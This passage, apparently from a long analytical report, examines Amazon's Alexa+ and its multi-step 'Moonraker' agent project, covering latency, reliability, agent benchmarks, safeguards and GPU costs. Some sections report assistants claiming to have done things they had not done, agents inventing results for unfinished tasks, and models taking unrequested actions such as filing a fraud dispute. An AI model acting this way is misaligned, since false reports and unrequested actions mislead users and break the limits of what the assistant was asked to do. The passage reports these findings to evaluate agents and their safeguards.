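Amazon also reduced the computation needed to process each prompt. Much of the prompt, including the general instructions and the list of tools, is the same for every request. With prompt caching, the system saves the model's processing of that text and reuses it. This works only up to the first point where two prompts differ, so the fixed text has to come first and the user's details last. Tran said that caching wasn't available when the team started, so Amazon had to develop it with its model suppliers. Caching would be especially useful in a loop, where each new prompt repeats most of the previous one.

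The order of the prompt also affects accuracy, since models tend to give more weight to text near the end, so engineers can't arrange it for speed alone. They also shortened the prompt by cutting unnecessary words from the instructions and replacing long identifiers with short ones, which the system changed back afterwards.

Another method, speculative execution, runs two models at once. A small, fast model predicts which function to call, and Alexa+ calls it while a larger model is still choosing. If the larger model chooses the same function, the service has already started or even finished its part. Otherwise, Alexa+ discards the result and calls the function the larger model chose. In the ride example, the half-second of service time could overlap with the larger model's 1.5 seconds, so a two-second step would take 1.5 seconds. Running both models requires extra computing.

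Tran warned that speculative execution is safe only when a wrong guess does no harm or the system can undo it. Partner functions that Amazon labels "read-only", such as one that retrieves a list of home services, are good candidates. Finding Sam's number and getting the ride options would be safe for the same reason, but booking the car and sending the text would not. Speculative execution would therefore take only one second off the original eight seconds.

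Amazon also trained its suppliers' models further on the kinds of requests Alexa receives, which made them faster at this work. Tran said Alexa became more robotic as the team tuned the system for accuracy and speed, and the engineers had to let some variety back in. They could vary the response to a remark like "I'm bored", which has many good answers, but Alexa has to do the right thing every time someone asks it to turn on the lights or book tickets.

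## How reliably can Alexa and similar assistants finish multi-step tasks?

A chain of actions is less reliable than any single action in it. If a request takes five steps that each work 95% of the time, the whole request succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), assuming the steps fail independently and nothing corrects a failure. If each step works 99% of the time, the request succeeds about 95% of the time.

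Checking and retrying can raise these figures a lot. If the assistant notices every failure and tries the step once more with the same odds, a 95% step becomes a 99.75% step (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95), and all five succeed about 99% of the time. If it notices only half of the failures, all five succeed about 88% of the time. Some failures are easy to notice, such as an error message from a ride company. But if the assistant books the wrong branch of a restaurant, the restaurant sends an ordinary confirmation, and the assistant may never detect the mistake.

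Retrying helps only if the second attempt can turn out differently. An assistant that has misheard a name will probably look up the wrong person again, and every request that uses an incorrectly linked account will fail.

Some actions are also unsafe to retry. If a shop's reply to a payment never arrives, the assistant can't tell whether the payment went through, and paying again might charge the user twice. A shop can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and ignoring repeats, but not every shop will. Payments and text messages may also be impossible to undo, so the assistant needs to catch mistakes before sending them.

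### Why Alexa+ was late

The internal Alexa documents that leaked in November 2024 described slow responses and also mentioned at least three target dates that year for announcing the new version, all of which Amazon missed (Del Rey, 2024, *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*). Testers gave the assistant an average satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, below the target of 5.5. The score doesn't show how much of their dissatisfaction came from slow answers and how much from wrong ones.

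The new Alexa also had problems beyond accuracy, according to the documents. Nearly 10% of people who actively used Alexa through an Echo, or 3.8 million, had devices that could not run it. Amazon also expected to launch it with just over 300 skills, compared with about 100,000 on the old Alexa.

Del Rey also wrote that some employees said the assistant as a whole sometimes got worse when separate teams, such as those for music or the home, tuned the shared model for their own purposes. This problem matters more for linked requests, because a request that combines two kinds of task needs the model to be good at both.

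In early 2025 Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's artificial general intelligence team, told the Financial Times that the company was still working to reduce hallucinations, false or invented information that a model presents as fact. They had to be "close to zero", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Hits Snags in Revamping Alexa Into Agentic AI*. Prasad said the services connected to Alexa received billions of requests a week. At one billion requests, an error in one out of 10,000 would mean 100,000 errors a week.

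Early users found many errors. According to The Next Web, one beta tester said Alexa had turned off a fish-tank filter and killed their fish. We don't know what the tester had asked for, so the cause could have been a misheard command, a confusing device name or a faulty Routine. Alexa can switch a filter back on in a second, but the fish may die before anyone notices it is off.

Alexa+ told a reviewer for Fortune (2025) that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. Kevin Roose of The New York Times found the early-access version worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks, according to 9to5Mac.

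### What reviewers found in 2026

Later reviewers agreed that Alexa+ understood ordinary speech much better than the old Alexa. Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?* (2026) called it a massive leap forward that sometimes overshot its goal. Consumer Reports also found it much better, especially for controlling a smart home, but still ran into odd glitches.

Alexa+ was still slow and had trouble controlling devices in at least some homes. The Daily Perspective's *Amazon's Alexa+ experiment shows promise, but hardware and speed issues persist* (2026), which recounts a month-long test by Wired, reported that responses often took more than 10 to 15 seconds. Alexa+ also struggled with a bathroom fan, which conflicts with Consumer Reports' view of smart-home control, perhaps because homes have different devices.

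The most detailed test is *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, a summer 2026 review by the technology journalist David Pogue. He gave Alexa+ 135 tasks on a new Echo Show, and it got about half of them right. It handled calendar requests without errors, including moving a meeting to another day. It also ordered an Uber once he had chosen a type of car and confirmed the trip. A food order got stuck because Alexa+ kept asking whether to use Grubhub or Uber Eats, even though he repeatedly answered "Grubhub".

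Alexa+ couldn't send text messages when Pogue tested it, although Amazon's own list of suggestions included texting a friend about a concert. Amazon told him the feature was coming. On his device, "book me a ride and text my friend" would have failed because Alexa+ couldn't do the second step, however well it linked the two. Amazon's help pages now describe texting through a paired phone.

Pogue also caught Alexa+ claiming to have done things it hadn't. When he asked for a playlist of Broadway opening numbers, it said it had created one, then played the finale of a musical. He eventually learned that the feature worked only with Amazon Music, and he was using Spotify. False claims are especially harmful in a chain of actions because the next step may rely on them. If an assistant wrongly records a car as booked, it could tell a friend to expect someone who is still waiting at home.

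Pogue's result doesn't mean that Alexa+ fails half of all requests. He took many of his tasks from Amazon's list of things to try, which features newer abilities more than the timers and music that people mostly ask for. One problem with his Spotify account also caused several failures. Amazon told him that most customers had a better experience and that it had begun fixing some of the bugs. But Amazon had recommended many of these tasks, so customers can fairly expect them to work.

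None of these reviewers measured how often Alexa+ completes linked requests. According to Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, Alexa+ can already turn on the lights in two rooms and open the blinds in response to one sentence. This is much easier than making a booking and then sending a message about it, because the actions don't depend on each other and all take place within the smart home.

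### How researchers test agents

Reviewers usually try a task once or twice, which isn't enough to measure reliability. Researchers instead use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that they can run many times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an influential one created at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a purchase or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, follows the company's rules and uses tools that read or change a database. At the end, software compares the database with the correct result, so an agent can't pass just by saying it processed the return.

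Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in each of k separate trials. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed under half of the tasks on a single attempt. On the retail tasks, its chance of succeeding in all eight trials was below 25%.

Models have since improved so much that these tasks no longer challenge the best of them. By 2026 they routinely completed more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on a single attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Sierra therefore added a banking test in which the agent has to search 698 documents for the right products and procedures. Its tasks typically take 9 or 10 tool calls, but some take as many as 33.

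*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 tasks from five business areas, such as hotel bookings and insurance claims. It ran each task 20 times and counted any attempt that made a wrong or unrequested change as a failure. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice agents on spoken tasks with background noise, including helping a pedestrian find an entrance in an unfamiliar city. The table compares success on one attempt with success on every attempt.

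| Test | Model | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra, banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
| Li and colleagues, business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) |
| Li and colleagues, business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 attempts) |
| Bhosale and colleagues, spoken tasks | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43.3% | 21.2% (3 attempts) |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and completed nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row. If every attempt at every task had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them that consistently, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3 scored only nine points lower on a single attempt but was much less consistent. Consistency matters at home because people can learn to avoid an errand that never works, but one that usually works may fail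 after they have come to rely on it.

### Spoken tests

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 of Sierra's written tasks into phone calls. The simulated callers have various accents, interrupt the agent and sometimes speak to other people, while the software adds street noise and drops bits of the audio. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing, while the voice agents completed 26–38% under these realistic conditions.

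Some of the failures resemble those that reviewers found in Alexa+. One agent reported that it had updated a customer's shipping address, but it had made no tool call. Others completed part of a request and left out the rest.

Voice agents then improved quickly. The best score on this test was 67% by April 2026, according to Sierra's *τ-voice*. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 84.7% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 by the end of October, roughly equal to what the best models scored in text in the spring. GPT-Live-1 handles the conversation itself but can pass reasoning and tool calls to a stronger text model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

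Voice agents still fail many tasks in harder spoken tests. The best agent that Bhosale and colleagues tested, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49% of tasks on a single attempt. Overall, the five agents misheard about one in six of the spoken credentials used to identify customers.

Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic completed about 1% of the tasks in that study, mostly because it did too little of the work. This is weak evidence about Alexa+, because Nova 2 Sonic takes in speech and produces speech directly, while Alexa+ recognizes speech first and then uses other models to choose its actions.

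### How closely the tests resemble household requests

A customer-service agent has to identify the caller and enforce its company's rules, whereas a home assistant works for the user, whose accounts are usually already linked. The assistant should therefore avoid the most common cause of failure that Ray and colleagues found, which was mishearing the names and email addresses that callers gave to identify themselves. Booking a ride and texting a friend also takes fewer actions than most of the business tasks, which need between four and nine on average, depending on the type of business.

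In other ways, tasks are harder at home than in a test. A test gives the agent tools designed to work together, while a household errand may involve companies that have never done so. People at home also leave more unsaid and speak with the television on, and real callers are less patient than simulated ones.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, comes closer to what people ask of Alexa. It contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, the largest of which has 135 devices. To pass a device-control task, a model has to make the requested changes and no others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85%. It passed 94% of simple commands but only 64% of tasks that involved setting up an automation, such as turning on the hall lights when a sensor detects movement.

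He and colleagues tested something closer to Moonraker. They gave five commercial voice agents five related requests at once, in settings that included cooking and household management. The agents completed and reported all five in 60–90% of conversations. When the user added a sixth request while the agent was working, they completed all six in 50–75%. They nearly always dealt with the new request but sometimes lost track of the earlier ones. Two agents invented results for tasks that had not finished.

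Each of those percentages comes from only 20 conversations, so one conversation changes it by five points. The agents could also work on the five requests in any order and never had to use the result of one request in another, as an assistant must when it texts someone a ride's arrival time. We therefore can't infer a success rate from these scores for Moonraker, or even for Alexa+, which none of the tests included.

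### Which safeguards suit a home assistant?

One safeguard is to limit what the assistant can do. Alexa+ users link each outside service separately. In All Global News' *First impressions of Alexa+, Amazon's upgraded, AI-powered digital assistant*, the reviewer found this slow but liked the control it gave. But permission to use an Uber account covers a $200 ride to another city as well as a short trip across town. A spending limit would protect the user better, and so would a list of devices, such as fish-tank filters and freezers, that Alexa can't switch off without asking.

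Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Sierra found that many models completed a banking task correctly and then took extra actions nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Bhosale and colleagues built several of their rules into the tools, which made some unsafe actions impossible.

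The assistant also has to identify who is speaking. A phone usually has one owner, but anyone in the kitchen can talk to an Echo, including children and guests. In "Text Sam", the name may mean a different person for each member of the family. Voice recognition can help the assistant choose the right contacts and calendar, but it makes mistakes, so it is a weak basis for approving a large payment.

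The assistant could also mistake a remark to someone else for approval. In one call studied by Ray and colleagues, the customer told another person "Give me a moment", and the agent replied, "Sure, take your time." A parent who tells a child "Yes, go ahead" could accidentally approve an order. For expensive purchases, asking for approval on the account holder's phone would be safer, though less convenient than approval by voice.

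Asking for confirmation before spending money or sending a message gives the user a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm, but only if the details in the question are accurate. Alexa+ told Pogue that a laptop started at $639 while its screen showed one for $696. An assistant asking a user to approve a price should take it from the order it is about to place, not from an earlier search or the model's memory.

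Frequent questions are annoying, and they become less useful as the assistant improves. Suppose Alexa reads out the details of every booking and asks the user to confirm them, and the user notices four out of five mistakes. If Alexa gets one booking in 20 wrong, it prevents one mistake for every 25 questions. If it gets only one in 100 wrong, it has to ask 125 questions to prevent one mistake, and by then many users will be saying "yes" without listening.

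The value of asking the user for confirmation depends on how serious a mistake would be. It is probably worth asking before booking a holiday, but not before turning on a lamp, which the user can turn off again. Users could approve routine purchases in advance, such as rides home that cost less than $25, so that Alexa would ask only about unusual trips.

Alexa sometimes has to ask for clarification rather than approval, such as when the contacts include two Sams and it needs to know which one the user means. But questions take time. In a study by He and colleagues, agents handling several requests sometimes delayed a finished result because they were still asking about another task. A question can even block a task if the assistant doesn't register the answer, as happened with Pogue's Grubhub order.

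Asking for confirmation doesn't prevent every failure, since an assistant can hear "yes" and then fail to act. Users therefore need a record of what happened, with details such as the ride company's order number or a text's delivery status, because the model's own account may be wrong. Alexa+ does keep a history of conversations, but when Pogue asked how to find it, Alexa+ directed him to buttons that didn't exist. The history also raises a privacy concern, because Amazon can see it too. With Pogue's permission, the company's engineers read all his exchanges with Alexa+ to investigate the faults.

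## Why would Moonraker cost more than $100 million in GPUs?

The reports don't break down the projection of more than $100 million, which comes from a planning document written early in 2026. Based on a rough calculation from published prices, $100 million is a plausible yearly cost for an agent that tens of millions of people use occasionally. But the same sum would rent several thousand GPUs, far more than the "hundreds" that Amazon reportedly lined up.

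### The cost of one request

If a company pays for a model by the token, a simple formula gives its yearly bill:

yearly cost = users × requests per user × model calls per request × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

A model call is one run of the model. The input tokens are everything the model reads in that run, and the output tokens are what it writes.

The list price was probably the same whichever Claude Sonnet model Amazon used in its late-2025 tests. In October 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the same prices for Sonnet 4.5.

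Suppose a request takes four model calls, and each call reads 8,000 tokens and writes 300 on average. The request then costs:

4 × (8,000 × $3 + 300 × $15) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.114

At about 11 cents per request, $100 million pays for about 880 million requests a year. That is about 17 million a week, whereas Rohit Prasad of Amazon said in early 2025 that the services connected to Alexa received billions a week. The documents leaked in 2024 imply that about 40 million people actively used Alexa through an Echo. If all of them had Moonraker, $100 million would pay for 22 requests per person a year, or about one every two and a half weeks.

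The token counts are assumptions, since Amazon has published none for Moonraker. The prices have also changed. Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5 at prices of $2 and $10 and planned to raise them to $3 and $15 in September 2026, but in August it made the lower prices permanent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, has the same prices. The table applies the example to several models, using Anthropic's price list and, for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the prices in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*.

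| Claude model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the example request | Requests for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 15.2 cents | 660 million |
| Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | $3 | $15 | 11.4 cents | 880 million |
| Sonnet 5 and 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 7.6 cents | 1.3 billion |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.38 cents | 26 billion |

Prompt caching would lower these costs. In October 2026 Anthropic halved the price of reading cached text with Sonnet 5.5 to $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal input price. If 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens in each call came from the cache, the request would cost about 3 cents instead of 7.6, not counting the charge for storing the text.

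Amazon's cloud customers pay the same list prices for Claude as Anthropic's own customers, or 10% more if they want the processing to stay in a particular region. The Alexa team probably pays a different price, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and has its own contract with it. List prices also include a profit margin. Since the planning document refers to "GPU costs", the team may be paying for processors by the hour instead of for tokens.

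### What pushes the cost up

The cost rises more than in proportion to the number of model calls, because the prompt in a loop grows with every result. Anthropic also bills customers for the tokens in tool descriptions and in the results that tools return, even error messages. Suppose the first call has 6,500 input tokens and each later call adds 1,000. Four calls then use 32,000 input tokens, an average of the 8,000 per call used above, and eight calls use 80,000. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, doubling the number of calls from four to eight would raise the cost of the request from 11 cents to about 28.

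A larger model does more calculation for every token. Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, although prices are only a rough guide to what a model costs to run. There is more reason to use a large model for a multi-step task than for setting a timer, because a mistake in one step can affect the later ones.

The "visual responses" in the Moonraker tests might also raise the cost. A model processes a picture as tokens, often a thousand or more. If it processed a 1,500-token picture in all four calls, the request would cost another 1.8 cents at Sonnet's 2025 price. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so if the model instead generated a 1,000-token layout for an Echo Show's screen, that would add 1.5 cents.

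Anyone who pays for GPUs by the hour also pays for idle time. A GPU that rents for $3 an hour costs 3 cents per request if it handles 100 requests in that hour, but 30 cents if it handles 10. A voice assistant has to answer quickly, so Amazon needs enough capacity for the busiest minutes of the day. If peak demand is four times the average and Amazon has no other use for the spare GPUs, each request costs four times what it would on GPUs that are always busy.

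At its peak during Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, the company's shopping assistant Rufus scaled up to 80,000 of Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, according to another re:Invent talk summarised by Kazuya. Moonraker would need far fewer chips for rides and texts, but a launch to all Prime members could still require a lot of GPUs before anyone knew how much people would use it.

### Do the reported GPUs add up to $100 million?

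$100 million a year is about $11,400 an hour, enough to rent about 3,800 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour. The reports mention only "hundreds" of GPUs, and renting 500 at that price would cost about $13 million a year.

Neither The Next Web nor Android Authority identifies the type of GPU. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a useful comparison because many companies rent it out. An index from the research firm SemiAnalysis put its average price at $2.80–2.84 an hour from October 2025 to March 2026, according to the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. One-year contracts were cheaper but rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour over the same months, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

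Rental prices have swung since then. By 7 September, the H100 cost $3.28 an hour on one trading platform, up 22% in a month, and the newer B200 cost $6.75 (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In mid-October, an index of actual deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

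Amazon charges outside customers much more. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists a server with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour on demand, or $6.88 per GPU. Customers who book and pay in advance get the same server for $5.97 per GPU an hour, according to *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026).

| GPU and type of rental | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 500 GPUs for a year | GPUs that $100 million rents for a year |
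|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $10 million | 4,900 |
| H100, actual deals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $12 million | 4,200 |
| H100, market average, January 2026 | $2.82 | $12 million | 4,000 |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $15 million | 3,200 |
| H100, Amazon, prepaid, October 2026 | $5.97 | $26 million | 1,900 |
| B200, September 2026 | $6.75 | $30 million | 1,700 |
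| H100, Amazon, on demand, September 2026 | $6.88 | $30 million | 1,700 |

None of these prices brings the total to $100 million. Even if "hundreds" meant 999, each GPU would have to cost more than $11 an hour. Buying the processors doesn't explain the figure either. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Publications*, a list of work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. 999 chips would have to cost about $100,000 each to reach $100 million, which seems too much even with servers and networking included.

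"Hundreds" may refer to servers of eight GPUs, the unit in which Amazon rents out H100s. At $3 per GPU-hour, 500 servers would contain 4,000 GPUs and cost about $105 million a year. But "hundreds" covers a wide range of costs, from $42 million for 200 servers to $189 million for 900, so the match with the reported figure is only weak support for this explanation. The retellings also refer to GPUs, not servers.

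A simpler explanation is that the hundreds of GPUs were for testing and the later projection covered a release. Testing is fairly cheap. If engineers ran 10,000 sample requests 20 times each, at 11 cents a request, one round would cost about $23,000. A round every day for a year would cost $8 million. The projection probably includes a larger expense, such as serving customers, holding capacity for a launch or training models.

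The total may also include other charges, such as fees for using Claude or a share of storage and network costs. The reports do not show which explanation is right, and more than one may apply.

### Why $100 million matters to a company this large

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026). Moonraker's projected cost of more than $100 million is less than 0.05% of that.

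The two sums cover different things, though. Capital spending buys data centres and equipment that last for years, and Amazon earns money by renting much of the computing to other companies. Moonraker's GPU costs would recur every year, and most of Alexa's American users get the assistant with Prime at no extra charge. Moonraker's managers also have to justify the cost against the rest of the Alexa budget.

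Much smaller sums attract attention inside Amazon. *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* (Morales, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon's internal figures on AI use, one routine coding task cost $1.8 million in Claude usage, 860% over budget. Moonraker's projected cost is more than 50 times that amount.

Amazon also gives up income when Alexa uses a GPU that a paying customer would have rented. At Amazon's on-demand price, 3,800 H100s would bring in about $229 million a year if customers rented them around the clock. Amazon could probably have found many customers for them when its planners wrote the document, because SemiAnalysis found that on-demand GPU capacity was sold out across the market from February to April 2026.

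More money doesn't immediately solve such a shortage. Amazon reportedly receives billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, but some sites don't have electricity for it yet, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). A product team could therefore have trouble getting GPUs even when Amazon is buying them in huge numbers.

### How long would the projection hold?

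Cost estimates for AI go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, work that cost $100 million at the start of 2026 would cost less than $8 million a year later.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of about 5 to 10 times a year, which would cut the same bill to $10–20 million. It also cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. The rate for household errands could be different from either.

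Anthropic's recent models show how such a fall happens. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-step work on a computer's command line, Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2%. Sonnet 5, released a few months earlier, scored 10.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). Sonnet 5 also costs 20 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. If Haiku 5.5 could do Moonraker's job in the same number of tokens, the 880 million requests in the example would cost about $3.3 million.

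Haiku 5.5 might not do the job well enough. It scored 72.4% on a test of operating a computer to finish long tasks, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. Amazon gets the full saving only if it accepts last year's level of performance, and it has good reason to use a better model for an assistant that books things for people.

Lower token prices can also overstate the savings. Sonnet 5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.6 but uses about 30% more tokens for the same text, according to *Claude Sonnet 5 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026). The same prompt therefore costs only about 13% less.

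Newer models may also do more work on each task. On two tests of office work, Sonnet 5 ran about three times as many agent loops as Sonnet 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*. Across a broader set of tests, the cost per task rose from about $1.20 to $2.29. The $2.29 figure assumes the $3 and $15 prices that Anthropic later cancelled, but at $2 and $10 it would still be about $1.53. Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5 costs up to 30% less per task than Sonnet 5. If the full saving applied to these tests, the cost would be about $1.07, slightly below Sonnet 4.6's.

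People may also use a better assistant more. If each request became 13 times cheaper but Alexa+ users made 13 times as many requests, Amazon's bill would stay the same. The planners were projecting costs for a whole year, so they may have allowed for both trends, but the reports don't include their assumptions.

Renting the hardware has not become cheaper either. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, yet renting an H100 cost more in autumn 2026 than it had on a one-year contract a year earlier. If Amazon had already reserved GPUs for Moonraker at a fixed price, a more efficient model would let those GPUs handle more requests, but the team would owe the same amount until the reservation ended.

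## How is Amazon trying to cut the cost of running Alexa?

Moonraker's projected GPU costs are small compared with the cost of running the existing Alexa. Around 23 July 2026, about two weeks after its Moonraker story, Business Insider reported on documents projecting that Alexa would incur about $1.7 billion in charges from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, in 2026. That was nearly three times the previous year's figure, and the cost per user was 60% above Amazon's target. Amazon had identified about $450 million in savings.

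Summaries of the story disagree about when the documents were written. TechNews dates them to late 2025 through early 2026, while another summary dates them to early 2025. The later date is much more likely, because in early 2025 Alexa+ had barely reached its first customers, so Amazon had no full year of costs to compare with a forecast for 2026. The later date would also make these documents about as old as the ones on Moonraker.

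### How far would the savings go?

The bill may have tripled because of growth rather than waste, since Amazon was rolling out Alexa+ at home and abroad in 2026 and expected many more users. The cost per user is more worrying because user growth doesn't explain it.

If the target assumed the same number of users as the projection, Amazon's target was about $1.06 billion ($1.7 billion ÷ 1.6). Savings of $450 million would reduce the projected bill to $1.25 billion, still 18% over the target. If the $1.7 billion projection already included those savings, the bill would remain 60% over.

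Moonraker's $100 million would be about 6% of the $1.7 billion, though it isn't clear whether the total includes it. The project would also use up more than a fifth of the $450 million in savings, so a manager who had just found those cuts would have reason to question it.

Amazon owns both AWS and Alexa, so the $1.7 billion is partly an internal charge. If AWS adds a profit margin, Amazon as a whole spends less than the Alexa team pays. The charge may cover storage and ordinary software as well as language models.

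### Using Amazon's own models

One measure was to send fewer requests to Claude and more to Amazon's own models. In August 2024, Reuters had reported that the new Alexa would run mainly on Claude because Amazon's own AI had fallen short, according to MacDailyNews' *After in-house AI effort fails, Amazon to turn to Anthropic’s Claude* (2024).

By February 2025, sources had told CNBC that Claude was handling most of the questions people asked the new Alexa. Amazon called this false and said that Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, including complex requests, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities*. Those four weeks ended before the early-access programme began in March, so the figure is weak evidence of how the public would use Alexa+.

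Even if Amazon's figure was right, Claude could have accounted for most of the cost. Suppose a conversation with Claude costs five times as much as one with Nova. For every 100 conversations, Nova's 70 would cost 70 units and Claude's 30 would cost 150, or 68% of the total. Moving 10 of Claude's conversations to Nova would cut the total from 220 units to 180, a saving of 18%. The factor of five is an assumption, but a gap like that would give Amazon a reason to keep moving work away from Claude after Nova had taken over most of it.

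Amazon may give up some accuracy this way, especially on hard requests. It could try the cheaper model, Nova, first on every request and use Claude only when Nova fails. At the prices in this example, a request that needed both models would cost six units instead of five, so this approach would save money if Nova succeeded more than one time in five. But Alexa+ would have to detect Nova's failures, and some, such as booking a car to the wrong address, produce no error message.

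Anthropic's *Claude and Alexa+* lists resistance to jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) among Claude's benefits for Alexa+. Amazon's own models would have to match that resistance, because an assistant that can spend money is an attractive target for misuse.

### Reusing answers and following fixed rules

Alexa costs less to run when it can answer a request without using a large model. According to TechNews, the documents described caching and more "deterministic" responses as ways to avoid unnecessary inference.

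Alexa+ can store a whole answer and reuse it without running the model again. If thousands of people ask how tall Mount Everest is, the model can generate the answer once and Alexa+ can repeat it. Alexa+ also uses prompt caching, which only avoids processing the same instructions again.

To do this, the software has to recognise when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. "How high is Everest?" and "What's the height of Mount Everest?" can share an answer, but "How old is the president?" and "How old was the president when he took office?" can't. If the software matches questions too strictly, it rarely reuses an answer, and if it matches them too loosely, it gives people answers to questions they didn't ask.

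Answers also go out of date at different speeds. Everest's height can be stored for years, a weather forecast for perhaps an hour, and a taxi's arrival time for less than a minute. An answer based on someone's calendar must never reach another household. If the model gets a popular question wrong, Alexa+ will repeat the mistake to everyone who asks until the stored answer expires.

"Deterministic" software always gives the same output for the same input. For example, a fixed rule can match "turn off the kitchen lights" to a command for those lights, much as the original Alexa did. This is faster and more predictable than running a large model. Several reviewers found Alexa+ slow or unreliable at these simple jobs, so using fixed rules for them could improve the product as well as save Amazon money.

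But a rule that matches only the opening words of a request can fire too early. Given "Turn off the kitchen lights when the film ends", it would turn them off immediately. Given "turn off the lights and text Sam", it might turn off the lights but never send the text. Before using a rule, Alexa+ has to check that it accounts for the whole sentence.

Rules and stored answers save less than the number of requests they handle might suggest, because those requests are already cheap. If half of all requests cost 0.1 cents each and the other half cost 1 cent each, handling the entire cheaper half for free would cut the bill by only 9%.

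They would help even less with Moonraker. The answer to a request to book a ride and text a friend depends on the time, place, driver and friend, so Alexa could reuse at most the plan.

### Getting more from the hardware

Business Insider also reported that Amazon was trying to get about 50% more capacity from the same hardware. If a processor that handled 100 requests a minute can handle 150, the hardware cost of each request falls by a third.

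Engineers have several common ways to cut the cost of running an AI model. A GPU can process requests in batches, which uses it more fully but may make the first person in a batch wait. Engineers can also store a model's numbers less precisely, so that they take up less memory and the chip can process them faster, though this sometimes makes the model less accurate. Better scheduling can also give a processor work when it would otherwise sit idle.

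Extra capacity saves money only if Amazon uses it. The Alexa team could serve more users without renting more GPUs, or give some GPUs back to AWS for other customers. It could also use the spare GPUs for Moonraker, but then Alexa's total bill would not fall.

Another option is to replace Nvidia's GPUs with Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects Trainium to save the company tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to add several percentage points to AWS's profit margin, compared with using other companies' chips for inference. According to the same statement from Amazon, Trainium3 gives 30–40% more performance for the money than Trainium2, so the same work should cost 23–29% less on the newer chip. Because both chips are Amazon's, we can't use those figures to work out how much Amazon would save by moving Alexa off Nvidia's GPUs.

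The move requires engineers to adapt and retest software written for Nvidia's chips. Herrera notes that companies are less tied to Nvidia's software for inference than for other AI work, which makes Alexa a better candidate than a training project. Alexa would also have to compete with AWS's customers for Amazon's own chips. Jassy said customers had reserved nearly all of the available Trainium3 capacity.

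Amazon can decide whether to stop using Nvidia's chips separately from whether to stop using Claude. Alexa+ reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, and Jassy said Bedrock does most of its inference on Trainium, so some of Alexa's requests to Claude may already run on Amazon's own chips. The Nvidia GPUs reserved for Moonraker suggest that at least some of its tests didn't.

### What Amazon pays Anthropic

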